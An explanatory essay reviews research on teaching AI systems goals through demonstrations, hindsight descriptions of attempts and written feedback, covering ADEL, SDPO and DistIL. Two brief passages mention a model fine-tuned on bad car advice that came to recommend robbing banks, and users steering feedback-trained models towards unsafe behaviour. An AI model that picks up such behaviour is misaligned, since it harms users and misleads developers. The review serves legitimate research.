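An experiment at Anthropic may be the clearest evidence that explanations can determine which goal a model learns from the same demonstrations. Researchers added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a model reads synthetic documents about how it should behave and why. One model read documents that justified its cheese preferences by affordability, and another read documents that justified them by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences. Each model extended those preferences to new questions in line with the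 value in its own documents. Because the demonstrations were identical, the difference had to come from the documents.

Examples still helped when models were also trained on explanations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this kind of extra stage with a charter of rules for a model, using documents that normally included many demonstrations of models following the rules. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations for two of the rules with the same amount of description, the extra stage helped less in both models they tested. Anthropic's experience also suggests combining examples with explanations. In another post, it reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that its best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others.

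### What the learner brings with it

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning could object that all of this makes demonstrations look less informative than they are. The children who watched a woman switch on a light with her head inferred her goal from a single demonstration because they assumed she had reasons for what she did. A learner with good assumptions can also infer a goal from one demonstration.

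A teacher's mistakes can help the learner estimate the size of a reward difference, if the teacher makes fewer of them when more is at stake. Boltzmann rationality is a common model of such a teacher. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the better action equals that action's advantage divided by a temperature, which is higher for more error-prone teachers. Suppose the teacher in the two-state lamp task presses 95% of the time when the lamp is off. The odds are then 19 to 1, and their logarithm is about 2.9. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the gap between r_on and r_off is about 3.3, whereas a perfect teacher would have revealed only that the gap was not negative. But if the true temperature is 2, the gap is about 6.5, and the learner cannot tell from these presses which temperature is right.

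Assumptions about the goal itself help in the same way. Langosco and colleagues write the inference as

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

where τ is the route the learner observes and R is a candidate reward. P(R) is the prior, or how plausible each reward is before the learner sees any behaviour. They tested a version of this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where every candidate goal was to reach some square. It could tell an agent that was heading competently for the wrong square from one that had merely memorised a route. They add that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. A prior made up of squares also has no entry for "switch on the lamp". So inverse reinforcement learning can recover a goal from actions, but much of the information about what goals are possible has to be there already.

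Pretraining is a more serious objection to the claim that imitation teaches only low-level skills. It is in effect behavioural cloning of human-written text, with tokens as the primitive actions. The model isn't given a separate list of goals or concepts, yet Wang and colleagues found features for sarcastic advice, understatement and villainous characters, which they think formed during pretraining. If they did, copying small steps can teach concepts as well as low-level skills.

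I think this objection succeeds against the claim that imitation as a training method cannot yield abstractions.

Language models learn by imitation, but they are limited evidence of what a teacher can convey by showing actions, because the text they copy is full of goals, reasons and names. A record of someone's movements around a kitchen does not contain the word "bake". Text has the properties that Zheng and colleagues find missing from primitive actions, and a model that imitates text benefits from them. Nguyen's complaint in *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?* was narrower and concerned learning what a particular person wants.

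A reward or a set of demonstrations can lead a learner to use an abstraction it already has, sometimes from very little data, but may not determine which one. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars could have learned just to be a poor mechanic, but it learned to recommend robbing banks. Better-chosen examples can rule out a wrong goal once someone has thought of it. An explanation can rule out several wrong goals at once if the learner responds to the meaning of the words rather than just their presence.

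## Learning from descriptions of what the agent did

A teacher can use words to train a learner that does not yet understand them, by describing what the learner has just done. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduces a training protocol based on this idea, called ILIAD. The learner tries to carry out a request in ordinary language, and the teacher then describes in words what it did. In the paper's introductory example, a robot is asked to bring a mug from the kitchen but brings a spoon, and the teacher responds by describing that action, bringing a spoon from the kitchen. The robot receives no score and no demonstration of how to fetch a mug.

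### Why a failed attempt is still a correct example

Suppose the learner is asked to "turn right, walk to the kitchen", and the teacher describes its attempt as "turn right, walk to the bedroom". The learner has failed, but its moves would have been correct if that description had been the request. It can therefore store the moves with the description and imitate them, as if someone had demonstrated how to get to the bedroom.

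The description also helps with the original request, since both contain "turn right" and "walk to". If a later description mentions going to the kitchen, the learner may be able to combine what it learned from both descriptions to carry out the original request.

This works only if the teacher describes attempts in the way people word requests. For example, "You wandered about and bumped into a chair" may be an accurate description, but people are unlikely to ask an agent to do that. Nguyen and colleagues call a teacher consistent if, for any attempt, the probability that the teacher gives a particular description equals the probability that a request fulfilled by that attempt would have the same wording.

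Reinforcement learning researchers had been using a similar method, called hindsight experience replay, since 2017. When an attempt misses its goal, the method relabels it with the goal it did reach. The learner can also use a reward function to score attempts against goals, whereas the learner in ILIAD has only the words it is given.

### The ADEL algorithm

ILIAD does not specify how the learner should choose what to try, or how it should learn from the description. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, ADEL (Activity-Description Explorative Learner), does both. They start from Bayes' rule:

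P*(e | s, d) ∝ P*(e | s) P(d | e)

Here s is the starting state, d is a request, and e is an execution, the full record of states and actions in an attempt. The learner needs the left-hand side, the probability that e is the right way to carry out d. The teacher's descriptions provide samples of P(d | e), but the learner still lacks P*(e | s), which is how often people want e, however they phrase the request. If most people send the robot to the kitchen, it should practise routes that end there, because descriptions of other routes will seldom match a request.

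ADEL estimates both unknown quantities together:

1. The designer supplies an exploratory policy, which makes sensible attempts without looking at the request. The designer also sets a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 and a shrinking factor β below 1.
2. The learner starts with an untrained policy and an empty dataset.
3. A task arrives, with a starting state s and a request d*.
4. The learner makes an attempt. The attempt comes from a mixture that gives weight λ to the exploratory policy and weight 1 − λ to the learner's current policy, which does look at d*.
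5. The teacher describes the attempt.
6. The learner adds the attempt and its description to the dataset.
7. The learner refits its policy to make the actions in the dataset as probable as possible, given their descriptions.
8. The algorithm multiplies λ by β, and the next task arrives.

The original request affects only the choice of attempt in step 4. The refitting in step 7 uses the description instead, so the learner is never trained to go to the bedroom when asked to go to the kitchen.

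Early on, the exploratory policy provides attempts worth describing. As the learner's own policy improves, its attempts come closer to what people ask for, so the exploratory policy's weight can shrink towards zero.

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues kept λ at 0.5. They also tried halving it every 2,000 training steps, down to a minimum of 0.1. With this schedule, the learner reached the target success rate in navigation after 304,000 episodes instead of 384,000, but its final success rate was slightly lower, at 31.4% instead of 32.0%.

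### What the convergence theorem covers

Nguyen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of ADEL converges when each task takes a single action. A longer task also fits if the learner chooses all its steps from the starting state alone, since the whole sequence then counts as one action. The simplified version has no exploratory policy. The learner begins by choosing uniformly at random among the actions in a set A, and updates its policy only at the end of each epoch, after collecting a fresh batch of descriptions. After t epochs,

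‖P*(a | s) − (1/t) Σ Pₙ(a | s)‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) √(2 ln|A| / t)

where Pₙ(a | s) is how often the learner takes action a in epoch n, averaged over requests. The left-hand side measures the distance between what people want done and what the learner has done on average. Four times as many epochs halve the bound. If the learner then makes attempts with its averaged policy and fits a new policy to the descriptions, the new policy converges to the right one for each request.

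The proof assumes that the teacher is perfectly consistent, that the policy can represent the best answer, that σ is above zero, and that the learner fits each batch perfectly, which in effect requires unlimited examples per epoch.

σ is the smallest singular value of a table with a column for each action and a row for each description. Each entry is the probability that the teacher would give that description of that action. In plain words, σ measures how well the descriptions tell actions apart in the worst case. If it is zero, the learner could change what it does without any change in the descriptions it receives.

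Suppose there are two actions, going to the kitchen and going to the bedroom, and people call each room by the other's name a fraction q of the time. Then σ = |1 − 2q|, which is 1 if they never do so, 0.8 if they do so 10% of the time, and 0 if they choose names at random. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 139 epochs when σ is 1 and 217 when it is 0.8. With a million actions and σ still at 1, it takes about 2,800 epochs, only 20 times as many as with two.

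This assumption rules out many abstract descriptions. If the learner can pass the sofa on either side and the teacher describes both routes as "switch on the lamp", the two columns are identical and σ is zero. The theorem then no longer applies, though the learner may be no worse off, since either route will do. An abstract description is meant to cover many action sequences, so the guarantee is weakest for the descriptions that would be most useful in teaching abstract goals.

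Two of the same researchers later studied how many descriptions a learner needs. In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) describe the 2021 analysis as only asymptotic. They score each attempt by the probability that the teacher would describe it with the original request, then add up how far the learner's scores fall short of the best possible. They show that for any algorithm, there is a case with K possible responses and T rounds where the expected total shortfall is at least proportional to √(KT).

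The proof uses cases with only two possible descriptions. For every response but one, the teacher chooses between them by a fair coin toss. For the remaining response, it slightly favours one description. With 1,000 responses and 100,000 rounds, it gives the favoured description 60% of the time. The learner doesn't know which response is the exception, so it has to try them more or less one at a time.

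Their algorithm, LORIL, avoids this by assuming that the descriptions depend on a small number of features of the response, and that the learner already knows how to compute these features. LORIL can then apply what it learns about one route to the bedroom to other routes, and its shortfall no longer depends on K. In an image-selection test where the assumption did not hold, LORIL's shortfall was still 4.8% smaller than the next best method's.

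### Navigation and word editing

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the navigation task, the learner moved through photographs of houses averaging about 117 locations each. At each step it saw a panorama and chose a neighbouring location. It succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the goal. Requests averaged 26 words, and the best routes took about six moves. The exploratory policy picked a random shortest path of two to six moves.

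In the word-editing task, the learner received a word and a request such as "replace all n with c". It had to write, one character at a time, a regular expression (a short piece of code for finding and replacing text). It succeeded only if the code produced exactly the expected word. The exploratory policy chose at random from a collection of regular expressions that were not paired with requests.

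The experiments compared ADEL with DAgger, an imitation learning method, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method for reinforcement learning. One version of REINFORCE received a pass/fail reward, and the other received a graded reward for getting close.

| Task | Method | Test success | Teacher responses to reach target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | ADEL | 31.9% | 406,000 |
| Navigation | DAgger | 32.0% | 45,000 |
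| Navigation | REINFORCE, pass/fail reward | 20.5% | Not reached |
| Navigation | REINFORCE, graded reward | 11.3% | Not reached |
| Word editing | ADEL | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Word editing | DAgger | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Word editing | REINFORCE, either reward | 0% | Not reached |

The targets were success rates of 30% in navigation and 85% in word editing on validation tasks. ADEL needed about nine times as many teacher responses as DAgger to reach the target in navigation and five times as many in word editing, because it had to discover the actions that DAgger's teacher supplied. It did about as well as DAgger on the navigation test, but on the validation tasks DAgger succeeded 35.6% of the time and ADEL 32.2%.

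The graded reward could provide more bits of information per attempt than the pass/fail reward, but it led to worse results in navigation. In word editing, REINFORCE never learned to write valid regular expressions.

The comparison with rewards is less clear than it looks in the table, because ADEL also had the exploratory policy. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it by setting λ to 0, ADEL's validation success fell to 0.0% in navigation and 0.2% in word editing. An untrained learner makes nonsensical attempts, so even accurate descriptions of them teach it little about the tasks people will request. The researchers report no similar help for the reward learners, so part of ADEL's advantage may come from starting with sensible attempts.

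In navigation, the exploratory policy alone reached 29.4%, compared with 32.0% for the equal mixture. In word editing, it reached 55.7%, compared with 88.0%. The researchers had expected a larger gap in word editing, where their collection of regular expressions covered a smaller share of the possibilities.

### Descriptions can be ambiguous too

Suppose the learner changes "embolden" to "emboldec" with code that replaces every n with c. The simulated teacher in word editing saw only the words, not the code, so it might have described the change as "replace the last letter with c". That description fits this word, but the learner would store it with code that replaces every n.

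Nguyen and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by running the learner's code on five words and showing the teacher all five results. If the same code turns "now" into "cow", the description about the last letter no longer fits, because it would have given "noc". The extra word helps for the same reason that moving the coin helped in CoinRun, where the coin had been at the end of every level. A teacher who has seen too few results can describe an attempt in words but still can't tell which description is right.

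### The simulated teachers

Nguyen and colleagues simulated the teachers in these experiments, using datasets of requests that people had written for known routes or word changes. For each attempt by the learner, a language model trained on these data proposed several descriptions. Another model tried to follow each description, and the teacher kept only those that led to roughly the same result as the learner's attempt. The teacher then sent the learner either one of these descriptions or an empty message, chosen at random.

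But if the attempt was close to the known correct answer, the teacher returned a request that a person had written for that task. Other attempts received a model's wording or nothing. So although the learner never received a score, whether it had succeeded still affected what it was told. A human teacher might do something similar by repeating the request when satisfied. However, the results do not show how well ADEL would work with a teacher who can describe an attempt but cannot recognise the right answer.

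The navigation teacher also depended on thousands of routes already paired with requests, the kind of data that ILIAD is supposed to make unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues reply that they used these data only to simulate a person and that the learner never had access to them. Word editing better shows what descriptions make possible. They built that teacher without any regular expressions, so in principle someone who had never heard of regular expressions could have taught the learner to write them.

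### Who has to learn what

Nguyen and colleagues compare the three methods by how much work each side has to do before teaching succeeds:

| Method | Feedback | Teacher's effort to learn how to give it | Learner's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstration | Highest | Lowest |
| Reinforcement learning | Score | None | Highest |
| ILIAD | Description | None | Medium |

A teacher who describes what the agent did can use a language they already speak, but the agent has to work out what the words mean as well as how to do the task. The agent can copy a demonstration directly. However, a demonstration has to use the agent's own actions, so the teacher must first learn to control the robot or write the code.

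The teacher's column covers only learning to give the feedback, not the time spent giving it. At 15 seconds each, the 406,000 descriptions in the navigation experiment would take a person about 1,700 hours. Nguyen and colleagues don't conclude which method is easier overall, because that depends on the teacher. Someone with a motor impairment might find it easier to describe a route than to steer a robot along it, while someone with a speech disorder might find steering easier.

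### Letting a model write the descriptions

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can save the teacher's time by writing the descriptions. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) tried this in a simulated home in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*. Their learner could pick things up but had never encountered the names of the ten objects in the room. It made about 10,000 attempts at "Lift an object", and the vision-language model Flamingo named the object in the last image of each attempt. After training on these labels, the learner lifted the requested object 64.4% of the time, up from 7.1%. When trained on perfect labels instead, it reached 97.9%.

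In another test, Flamingo labelled the same set of attempts twice, first with the object's name and then with its colour. A learner trained on the names succeeded in 83.0% of tests on names, and one trained on the colours succeeded in 80.6% of tests on colours. A record of a robot lifting a red chair does not show whether the object or its colour matters, but a description that mentions only one of them does.

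Wrong descriptions did more harm than irrelevant ones. When Sumers and colleagues gave Flamingo examples of the ten names, the share of labels containing the correct name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the learner's success fell to 52.9%. Without the examples, Flamingo's errors were often irrelevant phrases that had little effect. With them, it tended to name another of the ten objects, which taught the learner the wrong meaning for that word. Discarding the least confident half of these labels raised success to 78.6%.

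More recent methods therefore check the descriptions. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels failed runs by language-model agents, accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support it and two separate model judges are confident that the run achieved it. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) weights each description by how well it matches the images from the route. Its agent receives expert corrections, as in DAgger, then also learns to reproduce its own route when given the description. On a version of the navigation task with continuous movement, this raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%, compared with 58.6% when every description had full weight. On a dataset with much longer instructions, the gain was only about one percentage point.

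Descriptions can also help reinforcement learning when every attempt at a request fails and the rewards provide no signal. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model described one failed attempt from a group, then judged every attempt in the group against that description. A robot that was supposed to put a green container in a bowl might get credit for putting tape in the bowl instead. The learner trained on both these new rewards and the original ones. On a physical robot, success on the green container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same reinforcement learning method without descriptions.

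In simulation, the robot learned to close a microwave partly from attempts that the model had described as opening it or putting a mug inside. It eventually succeeded 94% of the time. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions between groups of attempts but left the rewards unchanged, success fell to 0%, so the robot depended on descriptions that matched what it had done.

They also tested an older method that only imitates the relabelled attempts, which is closer to ADEL. After 20 training steps on a set of ten tasks, it reached 1.5% success, compared with 22.8% for rewards alone and 29.1% for their combination of rewards and descriptions. The older method had no exploratory policy like ADEL's and differs from it in other ways, so this result does not show that ADEL would fail on these tasks.

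Xu and colleagues' method still needs the robot to do something worth describing. If the robot only hovers near an object without touching it, the vision-language model is supposed to answer "Nothing", and the method discards that description.

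## Turning written feedback into lasting changes in a language model

Suppose a user asks a language model for an email to her manager and gets a chatty draft. She asks for a more formal one, and the model writes it. A week later, in a new conversation, the model writes her another chatty email. Her correction worked in the first conversation only because it was in the model's context, the text the model processes when it writes. The correction did not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the new conversation began with an empty context. Corrections can also be lost within a long conversation. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* that context size is limited, so early instructions to a robot can drop out as later ones accumulate.

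Self-distillation is one way to make corrections last. It trains a model to behave without the feedback as it already does when the feedback is in its context. The model must understand the feedback from the start, unlike the learner in ILIAD, which had to learn what its teacher's descriptions meant.

### How self-distillation works

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). It repeats four steps:

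1. The model receives a question x and writes an answer y.
2. The model gets written feedback f on the answer, such as an error message.
3. The model goes over the same answer again with f added to its context. It writes nothing new. It only calculates how likely each token would have been if it had known the feedback.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions without the feedback move closer to its predictions with it.

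In one example, the model Qwen3-8B was asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answered with `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n because Python stops just before the second number. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model was given this feedback, its predictions changed mainly at the end of the range, although nobody had shown it a corrected program.

Training minimises

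L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where θ stands for the weights and y₍<t₎ for the part of the answer before token t. The first distribution is the model's prediction without feedback and the second is its prediction with it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. The algorithm holds the second distribution fixed during each update, since the model could otherwise close the gap by learning to ignore feedback.

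Suppose the model gives the plus sign in `n + 1` a probability of 90% without the feedback and 10% with it. The token's score is the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.9, or −2.2, so training makes that token less likely. A token with the same probability in both cases gets a score of zero. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method, instead gives every token in an answer the same score, based on how the whole answer compares with the model's other attempts.

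The on-policy distillation described earlier also scores each token, but it needs a stronger model to do so. In SDPO, the informed model's only advantage is that it has read the feedback.

### What error messages add to a pass/fail reward

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The program that ran the code reported errors and which tests the code failed. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

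If any of the model's attempts at a problem had passed, the informed model received that solution along with the error messages. After 60 training steps, error messages alone had raised accuracy to 39.9%, the model's own correct solutions alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. SDPO can also work without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own correct answers, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher in biology.

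Written feedback matters most before the first success, when a pass/fail reward is always zero. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They compared three methods, allowing each up to 2,750 attempts per problem. Independent attempts found a solution in 41.5% of runs. Keeping the feedback in the context did worse, at 35.6%, possibly because the context filled up after about 1,000 attempts and the oldest feedback had to be dropped. Training on the feedback with SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs.

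For most of the hard problems in these tests, a single round of feedback never led the original model to a correct answer. The feedback could still improve individual tokens, and those improvements added up over many updates. But a model that is bad at using feedback produces a poor training signal for itself. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although its advantage over GRPO grew with model size.

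The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a reference solution with a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step. Self-distillation from the critique scored 5.27 points higher than from the solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. They found that the critique changed scores only for tokens where the reasoning went wrong. A reference solution may take a different route, which would make even correct steps look unlikely.

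### Learning from the revised answer, or from the critique

Code can be rerun at any time to get another error message, but a person who criticised one draft may not be available to criticise the next. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that feedback is available only during training, and evaluates the model on its first answer to a new question.

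In one version of self-distillation, the model writes an answer, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes the revised answer more likely as a reply to the original question without the critique. It weights each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of first attempts succeed and every revision does, each revision gets a weight of 0.75. Comparing revisions with one another, as GRPO would, gives each a weight of zero here, so the model would learn nothing from critiques that always worked.

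SDPO re-scores the original answer, which requires no reward. Song and colleagues' method must generate a second answer, but it can check whether the critique helped before learning from the result.

Their second method, feedback modeling, combines reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the critique of its answer. The model can learn from the many tokens in a critique even when a failed attempt earns no reward.

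The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. All scores in the table are for first answers without feedback.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
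| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were much smaller on mathematics than on the puzzles, where the training and test problems were more alike. Song and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO on whole conversations, including the critique and the revision. It learned to revise well, but its first answers to Knights and Knaves were right only 35.2% of the time, no better than after training without critiques.

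Replacing the critiques with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct made self-distillation less effective. So the content of the critiques mattered, although some of it may have been knowledge that the much larger critic had and the learner lacked.

### Two ways self-distillation can fail

Self-distillation trains a model towards the predictions it makes when given feedback, on the assumption that it does better with feedback than without it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that an update can make the model worse even when this assumption holds.

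Their example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last two rows show the approximate effect of one small update.

| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without feedback | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Model with feedback | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
| After an update with SDPO's objective | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.38 |
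| After an update with DistIL's objective | 14% | 54% | 32% | 0.41 |

Without feedback, the model assigns the mediocre answer 60 times the probability it would with feedback. SDPO's objective compares probabilities by their ratio, so the update mostly suppresses that answer. Much of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, and the average reward falls. If the model's predictions with feedback stayed fixed, repeated updates would eventually bring its predictions without feedback into line with them, and the drop in reward would be temporary. In practice, the predictions with feedback usually change as the model trains.

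SDPO's other failure is that it doesn't correct early decisions that cause problems later. Suppose a program starts with a poor choice of data structure, but the informed model's predictions don't differ from the code until ten lines later. SDPO corrects the later lines but treats the beginning as fixed, so it leaves the data structure unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which this kind of training gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while training that traces such differences back to the first step reaches 2/5.

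Their method, DistIL (distributional imitation learning), changes both parts. It minimises the cross-entropy

−Σₐ π_T(a) log π_θ(a)

at each position, where π_T(a) is the informed model's probability for token a and π_θ(a) is the uninformed model's. An idealised small update then moves the model directly towards the informed one, which raises the average reward if the informed model is better. DistIL also penalises early tokens that lead to more disagreement later. Like DAgger, it gets the teacher's advice on states the learner reached itself, but the advice can be a whole distribution of actions instead of one. The objective can also work with sampled actions, so in principle a person could supply them.

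On LiveCodeBench, GRPO solved 40.5% of problems, SDPO 46.7% and DistIL 48.2%, so SDPO already achieved most of DistIL's improvement over GRPO. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 71.1% with GRPO, 73.0% with SDPO and 76.1% with DistIL. Agrawal and colleagues also trained on 738 mathematics problems that a related model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO learned nothing from these problems. DistIL, which used reference solutions as feedback, beat the next-best method by 3.8 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, when training a 4-billion-parameter model.

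### Training a model to be easier to teach

A model can also learn to use corrections better without remembering any particular correction. Liang and colleagues call this teachability and measure it by the number of messages a person sends before the model succeeds.

The researchers had 35 people with no robotics background teach 78 tasks to five kinds of robot, mostly in simulation. A person typed an instruction, such as to give a high five with the left hand, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote code that described the desired movement. The person watched the robot and typed corrections in ordinary language, for up to seven rounds. They kept 299 successful conversations and trained the model to predict the rest of each one from any point, including what the person would type next.

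The trained model used these predictions to plan. At every turn, it generated eight possible continuations of the conversation, picked the one that reached success in the fewest turns, and sent the robot the first piece of code from that continuation. The method is called language model predictive control, after a robotics technique that also plans several steps ahead, takes the first step, and plans again.

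On 27 tasks that were not in the training data, success rose from 39.4% to 66.3%, and the average number of messages in a successful conversation fell from 2.4 to 1.9. These counts include the first instruction, so the average number of corrections fell from 1.4 to 0.9. The people did not know which model they were teaching.

Part of this improvement came from better first attempts, which succeeded 34.8% of the time instead of 17.5%. The trained model also used corrections better, eventually succeeding in 48% of conversations where the first attempt failed, compared with 27% for the original model. A variant that learned to produce the final code immediately needed fewer messages in its successful conversations (1.6), but recovered from only 31% of failed first attempts. Learning how people correct mistakes seems to have helped the model recover from failures more than learning only the final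 code did.

On physical robots, the success rate across eight tasks rose from 53.8% to 75%, but successful conversations still took 2.9 messages on average. Each task had only four or five trials per model.

The quality of the teachers also mattered. Liang and colleagues labelled conversations from the ten most successful people "top-user" and had the model always plan as if it were talking to one of them. In tests on two of the robots, removing the label lowered success on new tasks by 10.5 points, even though those ten people had covered only 11 of the training tasks.

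In the multi-turn lessons of *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the teacher giving hints can be a copy of the learner that sees the correct answer. The learner is rewarded if it reaches that answer within a set number of turns. In tests of existing models, a check for hints that gave the answer away flagged only 0.3% of cases. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answer whatever the hint. After the training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard mathematics with feedback.

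*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) supports this focus on the learner. It tested 13 open models as both students and teachers and found that the student's ability to use feedback explained more of the improvement than the choice of teacher did. It also warns that a model may improve over several turns just because it gets more attempts, so researchers should compare feedback with plain retries.

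### Learning from what users type next

People who use chatbots already write a great deal of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user retried a request with added feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

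The simplest way to use these messages is to turn them into scores. *WildReward* (2026) uses a rubric to rate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5, which reduces each message to at most 2.3 bits of information. A complaint about tone could get the same rating as one about a wrong date.

Jin and colleagues used the content of users' feedback to train a language model. The model rewrote each unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's next message, and was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. It also used a summary of each user's preferences from earlier conversations. Training raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by a model on behalf of 100 users. But training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised it to 46.3%, so the feedback added less than a third of the gain. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the original in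 72.6% of comparisons.

Without a quality filter, the same method gained only about 2.5 points, because real follow-ups include harmful requests and feedback that contradicts the original question.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to the same kind of data, treating the user's next message as feedback whatever its content. In one example, a user asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, got a full sentence, and complained. When the model was shown the complaint, it gave the extra words a lower probability, so training would discourage them. When the next message was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the model's predictions barely changed and it learned almost nothing.

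The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When they instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the conversations, its score fell to 18.9%. Users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations, and imitation gave the model no way to learn from it.

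Learning from every user also lets users teach the model things the developer would not want. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO does not distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Whether the feedback conveys a new goal

These studies use feedback from very different sources, and in most of them something other than the feedback had already set the goal:

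| Study | Source of feedback in training | What set the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Program errors, failed tests, the model's own solutions | The question and its tests |
| Song and colleagues | A larger language model | The question or writing prompt |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Program errors, the model's own solutions, reference solutions | The question and its answer |
| Liang and colleagues | People | An assigned task, which a person put into words |
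| Jin and colleagues | Real users, plus simulated ones for mathematics | The user's request and preferences |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users, plus simulated ones for personal preferences | The user's request and preferences |

A model can learn from a division-by-zero error why its program failed. The question already stated the program's purpose, so the feedback helps the model achieve the goal without changing it. The same is true of critiques of logic puzzles. "Don't include n" is different because the program did what the question seemed to ask, and the feedback changed or clarified the request. But the example was only an illustration, and the sentence does not specify whether the model should leave out n just this time or whenever someone asks for numbers up to n.

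The best evidence about goals comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments on personal preferences. Their simulated users had a preference, such as for short, casual summaries, that their requests did not mention. After 50 interactions, a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model reversed its behaviour. So feedback alone can change what a model aims for, and the change lasts when the feedback is no longer in its context. However, the same model played the user and judged the results, and the trained model could already write short, casual text, so it only had to learn which of several familiar styles to use.

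Liang and colleagues' participants taught the model new tasks. The model learned about each task from the conversation and did not retain what it learned, but it did retain a better way of responding to teachers.

None of these experiments shows a model acquiring a lasting goal that it could not have followed from a short instruction. Self-distillation would have difficulty producing one, because it can preserve only what the model does after reading the feedback. Suppose a family has its own name for the way it sets the table on Sundays, and a user tells the model to use that arrangement, giving only the name. If the model has never seen the name, the correction will not improve its predictions, and training will have nothing useful to preserve.

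## Working out what the instructor means

Most instructions leave something unspecified. The feedback "Don't include n", for example, could apply once or always. A learner can often narrow down what the teacher wants by considering why the teacher chose one message over another, which is called pragmatic inference. If Alice tells Bob that she ate some of the cookies, he will usually conclude that she left some, because she could just as easily have said "all".

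John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed a rule for this kind of inference in a 2020 blog post, *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and a communication prior is the assumption that speakers choose their words in order to be understood.

### Three objects and three messages

Suppose Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue circle, and Bob considers all three equally likely. She can send him only one word, "red", "circle" or "blue", and he has to work out which object she has. This example is adapted from Wentworth's, which uses different objects and takes one fewer update.

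Bob starts with what the word literally means:

P₀(X | "M") ∝ P(M | X) P(X)

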